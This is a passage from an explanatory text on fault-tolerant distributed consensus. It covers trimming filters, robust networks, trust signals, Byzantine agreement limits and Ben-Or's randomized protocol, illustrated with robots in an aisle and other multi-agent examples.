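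The first part penalises an agent for moving away from its starting value, and the second penalises differences between linked agents. Because the second part uses the plain difference and not its square, a neighbour at 100 pulls as hard as a neighbour at 7. The designer chooses the strength of that pull, λ. With λ = 1, the normal agents in the four-agent example settle at 5, and they would still do so if the fourth agent reported a million.

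The protection depends on λ. In this example, λ must be at least 1 for the normal agents to pull one another into agreement, but each increase also strengthens the stubborn agent's pull. At λ = 3, the normal agents settle at 7, outside their starting range. Ben-Ameur and colleagues guarantee a limit on how far a stubborn agent can drag the group, but that limit can lie outside the group's starting range.

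### What it takes to detect a bad agent

The rival approach is to find the faulty agent and exclude it, which gives a better result when it works. If the three normal agents cut off the fourth and restart from 2, 4 and 6, they get exactly 4, whereas the capped pull gave 5. *Average consensus with resilience and privacy guarantees without losing accuracy* proves that, under certain assumptions, its algorithm reaches the exact average of the non-faulty agents as long as the number of faulty agents does not exceed the designer's chosen limit *f*. Ben-Ameur and colleagues agree that removing bad agents first helps whenever it is feasible, but they object that some may be undetectable and others may take complicated, resource-intensive algorithms to find.

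In the group of four, the bad agent is easy to detect because every agent receives every value. After the first step, any agent can calculate that the fourth should report 28. It reports 100, so it has broken the rule.

In the aisle, the robots soon lack the information to make the same check. In the second round, robot 5 should broadcast the average of 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, which is 25. Robot 4 receives the first four numbers but is out of range of robot 7, which sent the fifth. If robot 5 broadcasts 20, robot 4 can work out that the missing robot would have to stand at 10 metres. Robot 4 would have received a message from a robot at that position, so the broadcast must be false. But if robot 5 broadcasts 24.4, the missing robot would have to stand at 32 metres, which robot 4 cannot rule out. Such small errors add up. If robot 5 otherwise follows the rule but subtracts 0.6 metres in every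 round, the group's meeting point moves by about 7 metres in a hundred rounds.

Bicchi, Fagiolini and colleagues (2008), in *Tolerating Malicious Monitors in Detecting Misbehaving Robots*, study the same problem with automated cars on a motorway. The cars must keep to the rightmost free lane, but one stays in the left lane. To decide whether it is breaking the rules, an observer needs the rules themselves, the suspect's position and speed, and the positions of all the cars that influence its next move. If another vehicle hides part of the road, the observer calculates whether a car in the hidden area could explain the suspect's behaviour. If so, its verdict is "uncertain". If not, it classes the suspect as non-cooperative.

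Reports from other cars can fill in the area an observer cannot see, but some of those cars may be lying. The observer trusts its own sensors first. It accepts a report about a hidden car only if that car could physically have reached the stated position in the time available, and if enough other reports agree. To withstand *m* malicious cars that lie together, it needs *m* + 1 matching reports. This rule works only if every car is visible to at least *m* + 1 honest observers, so tolerating more liars requires denser traffic. Most nearby cars must also be honest, and each message must be traceable to its sender. Radio range must cover the distance within which the observer has to react to a suspect, plus the distance at which other cars influence that suspect.

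Methods that guarantee detection from the exchanged values alone need even more. LeBlanc and Koutsoukos describe an exact algorithm that finds up to *k* misbehaving agents, but it requires every agent to know the structure of the whole network and do heavy computation. The network's connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it, must also be at least 2*k* + 1. Finding one bad agent therefore requires a connectivity of at least three. The aisle's connectivity is only two, because the network splits if robots 5 and 6 both fail.

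### Evidence from outside the messages

Robots can also check their neighbours using information other than the values those neighbours send. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each message comes with a trust signal, a number between 0 and 1 that the receiving agent obtains from a physical measurement. The paper's main example of such a measurement is the direction from which a radio signal arrives. If one device pretends to be several robots, the signals that seem to come from different robots will have nearly identical directional patterns.

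A single trust signal may be wrong, so each agent keeps a running total for every neighbour, adding each signal's value minus one half. The agent includes a neighbour in its average as long as that neighbour's total is zero or more. If the total is negative, the agent gives the neighbour a weight of zero, but it keeps recording signals and can readmit the neighbour later.

Yemini and colleagues prove that the normal agents reach consensus with probability 1, however many malicious agents there are. Older results required the malicious agents to number less than half of the network's connectivity. The new guarantee has three conditions:

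- The normal agents must form a connected network among themselves.
- Trust signals must average above one half for normal neighbours and below one half for malicious ones.
- The signals must be independent of one another.

However, the agents may still agree on the wrong value. Until an agent has classified its neighbours correctly, malicious ones influence its average and it may ignore normal ones. Yemini and colleagues therefore let the agents collect trust signals for a while before they start averaging. The likely error shrinks the longer the agents wait, and the paper's bound on it falls exponentially with the waiting time.

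In the simulations, 15 normal agents faced up to 30 malicious ones, each connected to every normal agent. The older results would guarantee protection against only two malicious agents in that network. The trust signals were weak, averaging 0.55 for normal neighbours and 0.45 for malicious ones. Even so, the error with 30 malicious agents was small after 100 rounds of observation, and the error was negligible in every case after 150. This held both for attackers that always reported the most extreme permitted value and for those that stayed close to the normal agents and drifted slowly.

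These simulations use trust signals designed to meet the conditions, which real signals may not meet. Yemini and colleagues acknowledge that the signals may not be independent if the robots and their surroundings stay perfectly still, because the same misleading reflection could then affect every measurement. The radio test also checks only whether a message comes from a separate physical robot, so an attacker who takes over a genuine robot and sends false messages from its radio would pass. Detecting that attacker requires a different check, such as comparing the robot's reported position with its position on camera.

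### After the exclusion

After a group excludes a bad agent, it still has to correct that agent's effect on the result. In Frost and Nieße's power grid simulation, the controllers began to respond 16 time steps after the attack started, and excluding the compromised agent restored the group's solution. The group could recover because its agents optimise repeatedly, whereas the three agents stuck at 77.2 build on one old average.

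Excluding a faulty agent may leave its work undone, such as running a solar installation, because there is no central controller to reassign it. Frost and Nieße suggest that controllers responsible for the same type of equipment could form groups, since they can already run it, or that agents could check a shared list of tasks that no agent is doing. They tested only the exclusion, so it remains open whether a group without a central controller can reliably reassign the work. Protection built into the update rule keeps the solar installation connected and limits the false values that the faulty agent can spread, but the agent may go on running its equipment badly.

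In a group without a coordinator, detection has to run on the agents themselves. A separate machine that ordered exclusions would be a new central component, and an attacker who took it over could remove any normal agent. Bicchi and colleagues put a monitor on every robot. In Yemini and colleagues' scheme, the trust totals set the weights $w_{ij}$ in the averaging formula, so detecting a bad neighbour and ignoring it are both part of the update rule. An agent without a camera or suitable radio can still filter out extreme values, because the filter needs only its neighbours' values.

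## Filtering extreme values, and the network it needs

An agent that cannot identify its faulty neighbours can still limit their influence by ignoring the most extreme values it receives. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses the best-known rule of this kind, W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). Under W-MSR, each agent discards some of the highest and lowest values it receives and averages the rest. The rule needs little computation and no knowledge of the wider network, but it works only if the network has enough links in the right places.

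### How the trimming filter works

The designer chooses *f*, the largest number of faulty neighbours that an agent should withstand. In every round, each normal agent then follows four steps:

1. It receives its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the *f* highest of the values above its own. If there are fewer than *f* such values, it discards them all.
3. It discards the *f* lowest of the values below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *f*.
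4. It adopts an average of its own value and the values that remain.

In symbols, the fourth step is

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_{j \in J_i \setminus R_i(t)} w_{ij}(t)\,x_j(t)$$

where $J_i$ contains agent *i* and its neighbours, and $R_i(t)$ contains the neighbours whose values it has just discarded. The weights add up to 1, and none of them may be smaller than a fixed positive number α.

In the earlier four-agent example, the normal agents hold 2, 4 and 6, and the fourth always reports 100. With *f* = 1 and equal weights, the first round goes as follows.

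| Own value | Receives | Discards | Averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 6, 100 | 100 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 2, 6, 100 | 2, 100 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 100 | 2, 100 | 4, 6 | 5 |

In the second round, the first agent moves from 4 to 4.67 and the other two stay at 5. The first agent's distance from 5 shrinks by two thirds every round, so the group converges to 5, and it would do so even if the fourth agent reported a million. With plain averaging, the same agents moved to 28 in one step and eventually to 100.

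LeBlanc and colleagues trace the idea to 1986 work on fully connected networks. The older filters always remove the *f* highest and *f* lowest values, even when an agent's own value is among them. They would be quicker in this example, because all three agents would discard 2 and 100 and arrive at 5 together. However, an agent with few neighbours may have little reliable information apart from its own value, so W-MSR always keeps that value.

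### Why the normal agents stay in range

The filter satisfies the safety condition for consensus: no normal agent's value ever leaves the normal agents' starting range. The proof is short.

Let $m(t)$ and $M(t)$ be the lowest and highest values that normal agents hold in round *t*. Suppose a normal agent *i* keeps a value *v* above $M(t)$. Only a faulty agent can have sent *v*. Agent *i*'s own value is at most $M(t)$, so *v* is above it, and *i* keeps *v* only if it has discarded *f* other values at least as high. Those values are also above $M(t)$, so they also came from faulty agents. Agent *i* would then have *f* + 1 faulty neighbours, which contradicts the assumption that it has at most *f*.

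Every value that agent *i* keeps is therefore at most $M(t)$ and, by a symmetric argument, at least $m(t)$. An average of these values also lies between $m(t)$ and $M(t)$, so the highest normal value never rises and the lowest never falls, which makes the starting range an invariant.

This proof assumes nothing about the network beyond the limit on faulty neighbours. It also covers Byzantine agents, because it depends only on what agent *i* receives, not on what the faulty agents send to others.

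In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) checked the argument with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a proof. They worked through the cases that LeBlanc and colleagues had covered in a sentence. Their proof of safety and convergence runs to about 11,000 lines and took six person-months. It assumes exact arithmetic, a fixed network and malicious agents, so it does not establish that a real program with rounded numbers behaves the same way.

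### What the filter does not give

Agents can be safe without ever agreeing. If the designer of the aisle sets *f* = 2, robot 5 discards both proposals from below and both from above, and keeps its own 25 metres. The other robots also discard everything they receive. Even when all ten robots are normal, no proposal ever changes, so the group is safe but never gathers.

Even when the agents agree, they may not settle on their true average. The average of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, but the filter gave 5 because two agents discarded the honest 2 as well as the false 100. If the fourth agent had reported −100, the others would have discarded high values instead and converged to 3.

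The filter also discards extreme readings from honest agents. Suppose the fourth agent is a temperature sensor that correctly measured 100 because it is the only one near a fire. All four sensors still converge to 5, although their average is 28. A trimming filter is therefore a poor choice when the rare reading is the one that matters. The filter also needs values that can be ordered, so it does not apply directly to messages in free-form language.

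A malicious agent can do more harm with a plausible value than with an absurd one. If the fourth agent always reports 6, the agent that holds 6 does not discard it, and the group converges to about 5.17 instead of 5. The effect is much larger in the aisle. Suppose robot 3 broadcasts 5 metres in every round and the others use the filter with *f* = 1. Robot 1 stands at 5 metres and receives messages only from robots 2 and 3. It discards robot 2's higher proposal and keeps robot 3's, which equals its own, so it never moves. The other robots come down to join it at 5 metres.

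LeBlanc and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation of 14 agents with starting values between 0 and 1, where the agent with the most links was malicious. Under plain averaging, the malicious agent pulled the normal agents out of that range and prevented consensus. With the filter, the normal agents stayed in range and agreed, but the malicious agent could still have chosen any result between 0 and 1 by holding that value from the start.

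The protection also depends on a correct *f*. Suppose a fifth agent joins the group of four and also reports 100. With *f* = 1, each normal agent discards one 100 and keeps the other, and the group converges to 100. With *f* = 2, the normal agents discard both and converge to 6, inside their range. But a high *f* can also stop all progress, as in the aisle, so the designer cannot just choose a large number to be safe.

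### Why connectivity is not enough

The methods in the last section for detecting faulty agents need a network with connectivity of at least 2*f* + 1. LeBlanc and colleagues show that the filter can fail in such a network even when every agent is normal.

In their example, eight agents form two teams of four, and each agent is linked to every teammate and to two members of the other team. The network's connectivity is five, which equals 2*f* + 1 for *f* = 2. Suppose the first team starts at 10 metres and the second at 40. Each agent in the first team receives 10 from its three teammates and 40 from its two contacts in the other team. With *f* = 2, it discards both 40s. Each agent in the second team likewise discards two 10s, so no agent ever moves.

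Connectivity counts the independent routes between agents, and this network has many. A method that traces messages along whole routes can use them. An agent with a trimming filter, however, receives only its neighbours' current values, and here no agent has enough neighbours in the other team for even one of that team's values to survive. High connectivity therefore does not guarantee agreement with this filter, and *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) concludes the same about a high number of links per agent.

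### Robust networks

LeBlanc and colleagues therefore use a different measure, which counts the direct links from a group to the agents outside it. For any group *S*, let $X_S^r$ be the members of *S* that each have at least *r* neighbours outside *S*. A network is (*r*, *s*)-robust if, for every two non-empty groups $S_1$ and $S_2$ with no member in common, at least one of these statements is true:

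$$|X_{S_1}^r| = |S_1|, \qquad |X_{S_2}^r| = |S_2|, \qquad |X_{S_1}^r| + |X_{S_2}^r| \ge s$$

In words, either all members of one group have *r* neighbours outside that group, or the two groups together contain at least *s* members with *r* neighbours outside their own group. A network that meets this condition with *s* = 1 is called *r*-robust.

The number *r* ensures that some agent receives enough outside values for one to survive the filter. The number *s* ensures that an attacker cannot take over all such agents. For example, LeBlanc and colleagues describe a network of two groups in which only one agent per group has three outside neighbours. If these two agents are malicious and never change their values, all the other agents, trimming with *f* = 2, discard every outside value, and the groups never agree.

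The main theorem of LeBlanc and colleagues is that, with at most *f* malicious agents in the whole network, the filter guarantees consensus exactly when the network is (*f* + 1, *f* + 1)-robust. Their proof that the condition is necessary turns the two-team example into a general attack.

If a network is not (*f* + 1, *f* + 1)-robust, it has two groups for which all three statements fail. Together the groups have at most *f* members with *f* + 1 or more outside neighbours, and each group has at least one member with fewer. The limit of *f* allows the attacker to take over all the members with *f* + 1 or more, and it does so. Let every agent in the first group start at 10, every agent in the second at 40, and all other agents in between. The malicious agents keep their values constant.

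Each normal agent in the first group now has at most *f* neighbours outside the group, and none of those neighbours holds a value below 10. The agent therefore discards every outside value above 10 and keeps its own value. In the second group, each normal agent discards every outside value below 40 and also keeps its value. The filter fails because the two groups never agree.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose the network is robust but the highest and lowest normal values settle at different limits. Let the first group be all agents near or above the upper limit, and the second all agents near or below the lower one. Robustness guarantees that one of these groups has a normal member with at least *f* + 1 neighbours outside the group. That agent cannot discard all of those neighbours' values, so it moves away from its group's limit by at least a fixed fraction of the distance. The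 argument repeats with slightly narrower groups, which keep losing normal members until one group has none left. Then every normal value is below the upper limit, or every one is above the lower limit, which is a contradiction.

Tekriwal and colleagues found that the published proof had left out several steps and that the order of "for all" statements in the theorem was unclear. In their clarified version, if a network is not robust enough, at least one combination of faulty agents and starting values prevents consensus, but other combinations may still allow it. A fleet with an inadequate network could therefore pass many tests and still fail if an attacker took over the right agents.

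### The aisle as a test case

The ten robots in the aisle meet the condition for *f* = 1, although each is in range of at most four others. If no robot in a group has two neighbours outside it, the group must contain every robot except a few that are at least five places apart. Any second group can then contain only those few robots, whose neighbours are all outside it, so one of the first two statements is true. Otherwise, each group contains at least one robot with two outside neighbours, which makes at least two in total. The aisle is therefore (2, 2)-robust, and no single malicious robot can stop the others from agreeing.

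Agreement takes longer with the filter. If all ten robots are normal, they need 46 rounds to bring their proposals within a metre of 27.5, compared with 23 rounds of plain averaging, because each robot ignores its more distant neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues also observed slower convergence in their own simulations. In a 2012 report, LeBlanc and colleagues prove that with *N* normal agents, the spread of values after *N* − 1 rounds is at most

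$$1 - \frac{\alpha^{N-1}}{2}$$

times what it was before. This bound is very cautious. For nine normal robots with α = 1/5, it guarantees a reduction of only about one part in 780,000 every eight rounds.

Other kinds of fault require stronger networks.

| Faulty agents | What the filter needs for consensus | Aisle with *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At most *f* malicious in the whole network | An (*f* + 1, *f* + 1)-robust network | Works |
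| At most *f* malicious among each agent's neighbours | A (2*f* + 1)-robust network is enough, and an (*f* + 1)-robust one is the minimum | Can fail |
| At most *f* Byzantine, in total or per neighbourhood | Normal agents that form an (*f* + 1)-robust network among themselves | Can fail |

If each neighbourhood may contain one faulty robot, robots 3 and 8 could both be malicious. If robot 3 always broadcasts 5 metres and robot 8 always broadcasts 50, robot 1 stays at 5 and robot 10 stays at 50. The same attack works against any agent with only 2*f* neighbours. The malicious half repeat the agent's own value, and the agent discards the values from the honest half. LeBlanc and colleagues use this idea to construct, for every *f*, a 2*f*-robust network in which the filter fails, so the guarantee for (2*f* + 1)-robust networks does not extend to all 2*f*-robust ones.

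A single Byzantine robot can also divide the robots in the aisle into two groups. Suppose robot 5 repeats its messages from the earlier example in every round, sending 5 metres to robots 3 and 4 and 50 metres to robots 6 and 7. Robot 4 then discards the only high value it receives, which comes from robot 6, and robot 6 discards the only low value it receives, which comes from robot 4. Robots 1 to 4 remain between 5 and 20 metres, and robots 6 to 10 remain between 30 and 50. If robot 5 were malicious instead of Byzantine, it would have to broadcast the same number to both groups, and at least one group would move towards the other.

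Moving robots may temporarily lose some of these links. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the network does not have to be robust in every round, as long as it becomes robust again within a fixed number of rounds. They tested this with their 14 agents by randomly deleting about half the links in nine rounds out of ten. The agents still reached consensus, but more slowly.

### Finding and building robust networks

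Checking a network is much harder than running the filter on it. The definition covers every pair of separate groups, and the number of pairs among *n* agents is

$$\frac{3^n - 2^{n+1} + 1}{2}$$

With ten robots there are 28,501 pairs to check, and with thirty there are about 100 trillion. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that the problem is coNP-complete. A bad pair is quick to verify once found, but the running time of every known method for ruling out all bad pairs grows exponentially in the worst case.

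Designers can avoid the check by building the network to be robust. In the method LeBlanc and colleagues give, the designer starts with 2*f* + 1 fully connected agents, and each new agent receives values from at least 2*f* + 1 existing ones. The resulting network is always (*f* + 1, *f* + 1)-robust, whichever existing agents are chosen. For *f* = 1, the designer starts with three agents and connects each new one to at least three others. Extra links never reduce robustness, so the designer can add them later without another check.

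Regular layouts are another option. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) studies networks in which agents form a ring and all have the same pattern of links. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* considers robots that communicate when the areas closest to them share a border, a common arrangement for robots that divide up a space. Links use energy and radio capacity, and *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) looks for networks that reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links.

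The recipe for adding agents also covers random networks built by preferential attachment, a model of how many real networks grow. In this model, newcomers are more likely to connect to agents that already have many links. The recipe allows any choice of neighbours, so these networks are robust if each newcomer gets enough links. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* also examines the Erdős–Rényi model, in which every pair of agents has the same chance of a link. As that chance increases in a large network, *r*-robustness appears at the same threshold as a connectivity of *r*. Networks like the two teams of four, which have high connectivity but low robustness, are therefore rare among large random networks. A designer whose robots work in two rooms joined by a corridor cannot rely on this result, because the robots' links depend on the building's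 layout and are not random.

### How exact Byzantine agreement differs

Computer scientists had studied a stricter form of agreement long before the trimming filter. Pease, Shostak and Lamport required all normal agents to choose exactly the same value after a finite number of steps, both in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) and in their 1982 paper on the Byzantine generals. If all normal agents start with the same value, they must choose that one. With *f* Byzantine agents and no signed messages, this requires at least 3*f* + 1 agents in total.

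The smallest impossible case has three agents, one of them Byzantine. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt's proof in *Easy Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Consensus Problems* (1986) does not depend on which rule the agents follow. Suppose some rule works for agents A, B and C. We add a copy of each, A′, B′ and C′, and connect all six in a ring in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′. The first three start with 0 and the copies start with 1. All six follow the rule, and each receives messages from one agent of each of the other two types, as it would in the group of three.

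Agents B and C both start with 0, and a Byzantine A could have sent the messages they receive from the rest of the ring, so they must choose 0. Agents A′ and B′ both start with 1 and could be facing a Byzantine C, so they must choose 1. Agents C and A′ are neighbours and could be two normal agents facing a Byzantine B, so they must choose the same value. But C has chosen 0 and A′ has chosen 1, so no rule can work for three agents. The same argument applies to 3*f* agents divided into three sets of *f*.

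Exact agreement with Byzantine agents also requires a connectivity of at least 2*f* + 1. If only 2*f* agents connect two parts of a network, half of them may be Byzantine. An agent on one side could then receive one value through *f* agents and a different value through the other *f*, and could not tell which was true.

### Why three agents can be enough for the filter

In a fully connected network, the filter needs only 2*f* + 1 agents to withstand *f* malicious ones. Three agents are therefore enough when one is malicious, even though three are too few for exact agreement when one is Byzantine. The filter can work with three because agents broadcast their values, which forces a malicious agent to send everyone the same value.

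With 2*f* + 1 agents in full contact, every normal agent knows the same 2*f* + 1 values. The median, the value in the middle of the sorted list, has at most *f* values above it and at most *f* below, so the filter never removes it. All normal agents therefore include the same median in their averages, which moves them towards the same point. The median also lies within the normal agents' range, because *f* malicious agents are too few to push it past all *f* + 1 normal ones. The spread of the normal values then shrinks by at least the fraction α in every round.

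Suppose two normal agents hold 2 and 6 and a malicious agent reports 100. The median is 6. The first agent discards 100 and moves to 4, then 5, then 5.5, while the second stays at 6. They converge to 6, which is within the permitted range.

A Byzantine third agent could send 2 to the first agent and 6 to the second. The first would see the values 2, 2 and 6, and the second would see 2, 6 and 6. Each would have its own value in the middle and discard the other normal agent's value, so neither would ever move. To withstand *f* Byzantine agents, the normal agents must be (*f* + 1)-robust among themselves. In a fully connected group this takes 2*f* + 1 normal agents, or 3*f* + 1 in all, the same number as for exact agreement. The four-agent group from the beginning of this section is just large enough, so its three normal agents would also agree if the fourth sent each of them a different number.

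Even malicious agents can defeat the filter in a group of 2*f* agents. With *f* = 2, two normal agents might hold 2 and 6 while one malicious agent reports 2 and the other reports 6. Each normal agent would discard the two values that differ from its own and keep its current value. All these numbers also depend on agents updating together in fixed rounds, since an agent that acts on its own clock may have to decide before some messages arrive.

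### Relaxing the conditions

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes a trade-off in which agents can run the algorithm with little computation, but the network must be robust. Methods that work on less robust networks usually give the agents more information than their neighbours' current values.

One option is to let agents relay values across several links. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) extends the trimming filter to these relayed values, which allows it to work in networks with fewer direct links. In the two-team example, each agent could receive values from all four members of the other team instead of two. However, the agents have to send more messages, and a malicious agent can alter the values it forwards. Each agent must therefore also consider the route by which a value arrived and how many routes a few faulty agents could control.

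Trust signals, such as those in Yemini and colleagues' scheme, are another option, because they require only that the normal agents form a connected network. The 2025 algorithm for exact averaging instead addresses the filter's bias, but its designer must still choose *f* in advance.

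## Random timing and coin flips against deadlock and deception

The trimming filter in the last section works in fixed rounds, with all agents updating together. Agents that act on their own clocks may wait for one another forever, and an attacker who can predict when each of them will update can show different values to different agents. Random choices help with both problems.

The two robots that give way to each other at a doorway stay deadlocked because both follow the same fixed rule from matching positions, so every attempt ends the same way. Each robot could instead flip a coin to decide whether to advance or back off. With probability 1/2, one advances and the other backs off, which clears the doorway. If both advance, collision avoidance stops them. They flip again whenever both make the same choice. They need two attempts on average, and the chance that they are still stuck after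 ten is 1 in 1,024.

A fixed priority, such as letting the robot with the lower number go first, would also break the tie. But if that robot has crashed, the other waits forever. The second robot could stop waiting after a minute, but this is safe only if a working robot never takes longer than that. No fixed rule solves the problem when delays have no known limit.

### Why a fixed rule can fail to decide

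Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, studied agents that each start with 0 or 1 and have to settle on one of the two. They proved that if even one agent may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the agents ever decide. In a deterministic protocol, an agent's state and the messages it receives fully determine what it does next.

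The theorem holds even when every message arrives intact and exactly once, an agent can message all the others in a single step, and only one agent has to decide. However, messages can take any length of time, and the agents have no synchronised clocks for setting time limits, so they cannot distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one.

In the proof, a state of the system consists of every agent's memory and every message in transit. A state is open if the agents could still decide either 0 or 1, depending on the order messages arrive in, and closed if only one outcome remains possible. Fischer and colleagues assume that some protocol always reaches a decision even if one agent crashes, then construct a run in which it never does.

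The proof first shows that at least one starting state is open, meaning that it can lead to either decision. Suppose that three agents have only closed starting states, and that they decide 0 if all start with 0 and 1 if all start with 1. Changing one agent's value at a time gives the starting states 000, 100, 110 and 111. Somewhere along this list the decision switches from 0 to 1, say between 100 and 110. These two states differ only in the second agent's value. If the second agent crashes before it sends anything, the other two receive the same messages in both cases and must make the same decision. One of the two states can therefore lead to either decision, which contradicts the assumption that all starting states are closed.

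The next step is to show that the system can deliver any waiting message and still be in an open state, as long as it may let other things happen first. Suppose this were false for a message *m* addressed to agent *p*. Delivering *m* would then always close the state, to 0 at some moments and to 1 at others. There would have to be two such moments only one step apart. Delivering *m* before that step would lead to 0, and delivering it afterwards would lead to 1. Both possible cases end in a contradiction:

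- If another agent takes the step, its order relative to the delivery of *m* makes no difference, because neither event affects the other. The same state would have to lead to both 0 and 1.
- If *p* itself takes the step, suppose that *p* pauses just before it. The protocol tolerates a crash, so the other agents must eventually decide without *p*. But *p* may only be slow. When it resumes, it can receive *m* first, which leads to 0, or take the step first, which leads to 1. One of these outcomes contradicts what the others have already decided.

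The system can therefore run forever without any agent deciding. It starts in an open state and goes round the agents in turn, delivering each one's oldest message in a way that leaves the state open. No agent crashes in this run, and every message arrives. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow such a run, because the protocol must be able to decide without any one of its agents.

The theorem does not rule out agreement in practice. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that works if a majority of the agents are running at the start and none crashes later. They also suggest making more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring only that the agents decide with probability 1. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* surveys the second approach and lists other ways around the theorem, such as failure detectors, which tell agents which others have probably crashed.

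### Ben-Or's protocol, round by round

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, responded to an early version of the theorem with a protocol in which agents sometimes flip a coin. It has *N* agents, of which at most *f* may crash, and it requires *N* > 2*f*. In every round, each agent follows three steps:

1. It sends its current vote, 0 or 1, to all agents, including itself.
2. It waits for *N* − *f* votes. If more than *N*/2 of them are for the same value, it sends everyone a proposal for that value. Otherwise it sends a blank proposal.
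3. It waits for *N* − *f* proposals. If at least one names a value, it adopts that value as its next vote, and if more than *f* name it, it also decides on it. If all the proposals are blank, it flips a coin to choose its next vote.

An agent never waits for more than *N* − *f* messages, so *f* crashed agents cannot block it. Each message carries its round number, which lets agents sort messages that arrive late. Agents go on to the next round even after deciding, but a designer can easily add a final announcement that lets them all stop.

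Progress depends on the coin flips, but they cannot lead two agents to decide differently. Two agents never propose different values in the same round, because each proposal needs votes from a majority, and any two majorities share at least one agent, which sent only one vote. If an agent decides 1, more than *f* agents proposed 1. Every other agent misses at most *f* proposals, so it receives at least one of these and adopts 1. In the next round all votes are for 1, and every agent that is still running decides 1.

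An example with three agents, one of which may crash, shows the role of chance. Agent A votes 0, and B and C vote 1. Each agent waits for two votes and two proposals. Suppose an opponent controls the order in which messages arrive and can observe every vote and every past coin flip, but not future flips. The opponent delivers the votes of A and B to both agents. Each then has one vote for 0 and one for 1, so it sends a blank proposal. Agent A receives these two blank proposals and flips its coin.

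If the coin gives 0, the opponent delivers the votes of B and C to agent C, which proposes 1. Agents B and C receive this proposal and adopt 1. The next round begins with the same votes as this one.

If the coin gives 1, the opponent delivers A's old vote for 0 to agent C, along with C's own vote for 1. Agent C also sends a blank proposal, and B and C have to flip coins too. With probability 1/4 both coins give 1, so all three agents vote 1 and decide in the next round. Otherwise the group is split two against one again, and the opponent can start over.

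The agents therefore have a 1 in 8 chance of matching votes in each round, so they need eight rounds on average. The chance that they are still split after 100 rounds is less than 2 in a million. An endless run like the one in the theorem still exists, because A's coin could give 0 forever, but such a run has probability zero.

Larger groups need a more careful argument because, within one round, the opponent can look at the first few coins and then choose which messages to deliver so that other agents adopt the opposite value. Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, therefore examine two rounds at a time. They show that whatever the opponent does, some sequence of flips in those two rounds leaves all agents with the same vote. There are at most 2*N* flips, so the chance of that sequence is at least $2^{-2N}$. They describe this as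 the first full proof that covers crashes of any number of agents below half against an opponent this strong, nearly thirty years after the protocol appeared.

Aguilera and Toueg show that sharing one coin, so that all agents who flip in a round get the same result, can prevent a decision, even though it might seem to help. If *f* is at least a third of *N*, the opponent can keep the group undecided forever with probability at least 1/2. Once one agent has flipped a shared coin, the opponent knows the result of every later flip in that round and can order messages accordingly. With separate coins, the opponent doesn't know the result of a flip until it happens.

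### The price of the coin

Every protocol of this kind needs a majority of working agents. If half the agents could crash, each half of the group might hear nothing from the other for a long time, assume that it had crashed, and decide alone.

Byzantine agents require higher thresholds. In Ben-Or's second protocol, a proposal or decision needs more than (*N* + *f*)/2 matching messages, and an agent adopts a value only after at least *f* + 1 proposals for it, so the *f* Byzantine agents cannot make an agent adopt a value on their own. The protocol also needs *N* > 5*f*. If all normal agents vote 1, an agent that waits for *N* − *f* votes may receive *f* false ones, which leaves *N* − 2*f* votes for 1. That exceeds (*N* + *f*)/2 only if *N* > 5*f*.

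Ben-Or left open whether a protocol could tolerate more faults. Bracha and Toueg (1985), in *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols*, showed that *N* > 3*f* is necessary and sufficient when the randomness comes from the order in which messages arrive. The same limit applies to exact Byzantine agreement in fixed rounds.

The number of rounds can be very large. Suppose 100 agents flip coins in the same round, and the opponent chooses which *f* votes each agent misses in the next round. With *f* = 5, every agent receives a majority for the same value if at least 56 coins match, which happens about 27% of the time. With *f* = 49, all 100 coins have to match, which happens about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts.

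Ben-Or acknowledges that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the size of the group, but proves that it stays constant if the agents run in step and *f* grows no faster than the square root of *N*. A random surplus of heads or tails is typically of that order, so it is often large enough to outweigh the missing votes. In this range, coin flips can reach agreement in fewer rounds than any deterministic protocol for the Byzantine generals problem, which needs at least *f* + 1 rounds even when the agents run in step.

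For the general case, Decentralized Thoughts' *Asynchronous Agreement Part Two* (2022), a blog post on distributed computing, gives an upper bound on the expected time that grows as $2^{2N}$, which is about a million for ten agents. It also raises the question of whether this could be reduced to $2^N$. The bound covers the worst possible opponent, so it does not predict how long agreement takes on an ordinary network. Agreement can be much faster when random delays disturb the agents' timing. Aspnes (2002) proves that, with such delays, a protocol for agents with a shared memory finishes in time at most logarithmic in the number of active agents. But such a result requires truly random delays, which an attacker in control of the network could prevent, whereas a coin flip inside each agent does not depend on the network.

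### Rounding at random

Ben-Or's protocol requires every agent to exchange messages with every other. *Resilient Randomized Quantized Consensus* (Dibaji, Ishii and Tempo, 2017) uses randomness in networks where agents receive values only from their neighbours and up to *f* agents are malicious. Each normal agent applies the trimming filter, averages the remaining values, and rounds the result to a whole number. Whole numbers suit agents with little memory or radio capacity, and they let agents reach exactly the same value, whereas unrounded averages may only get closer together.

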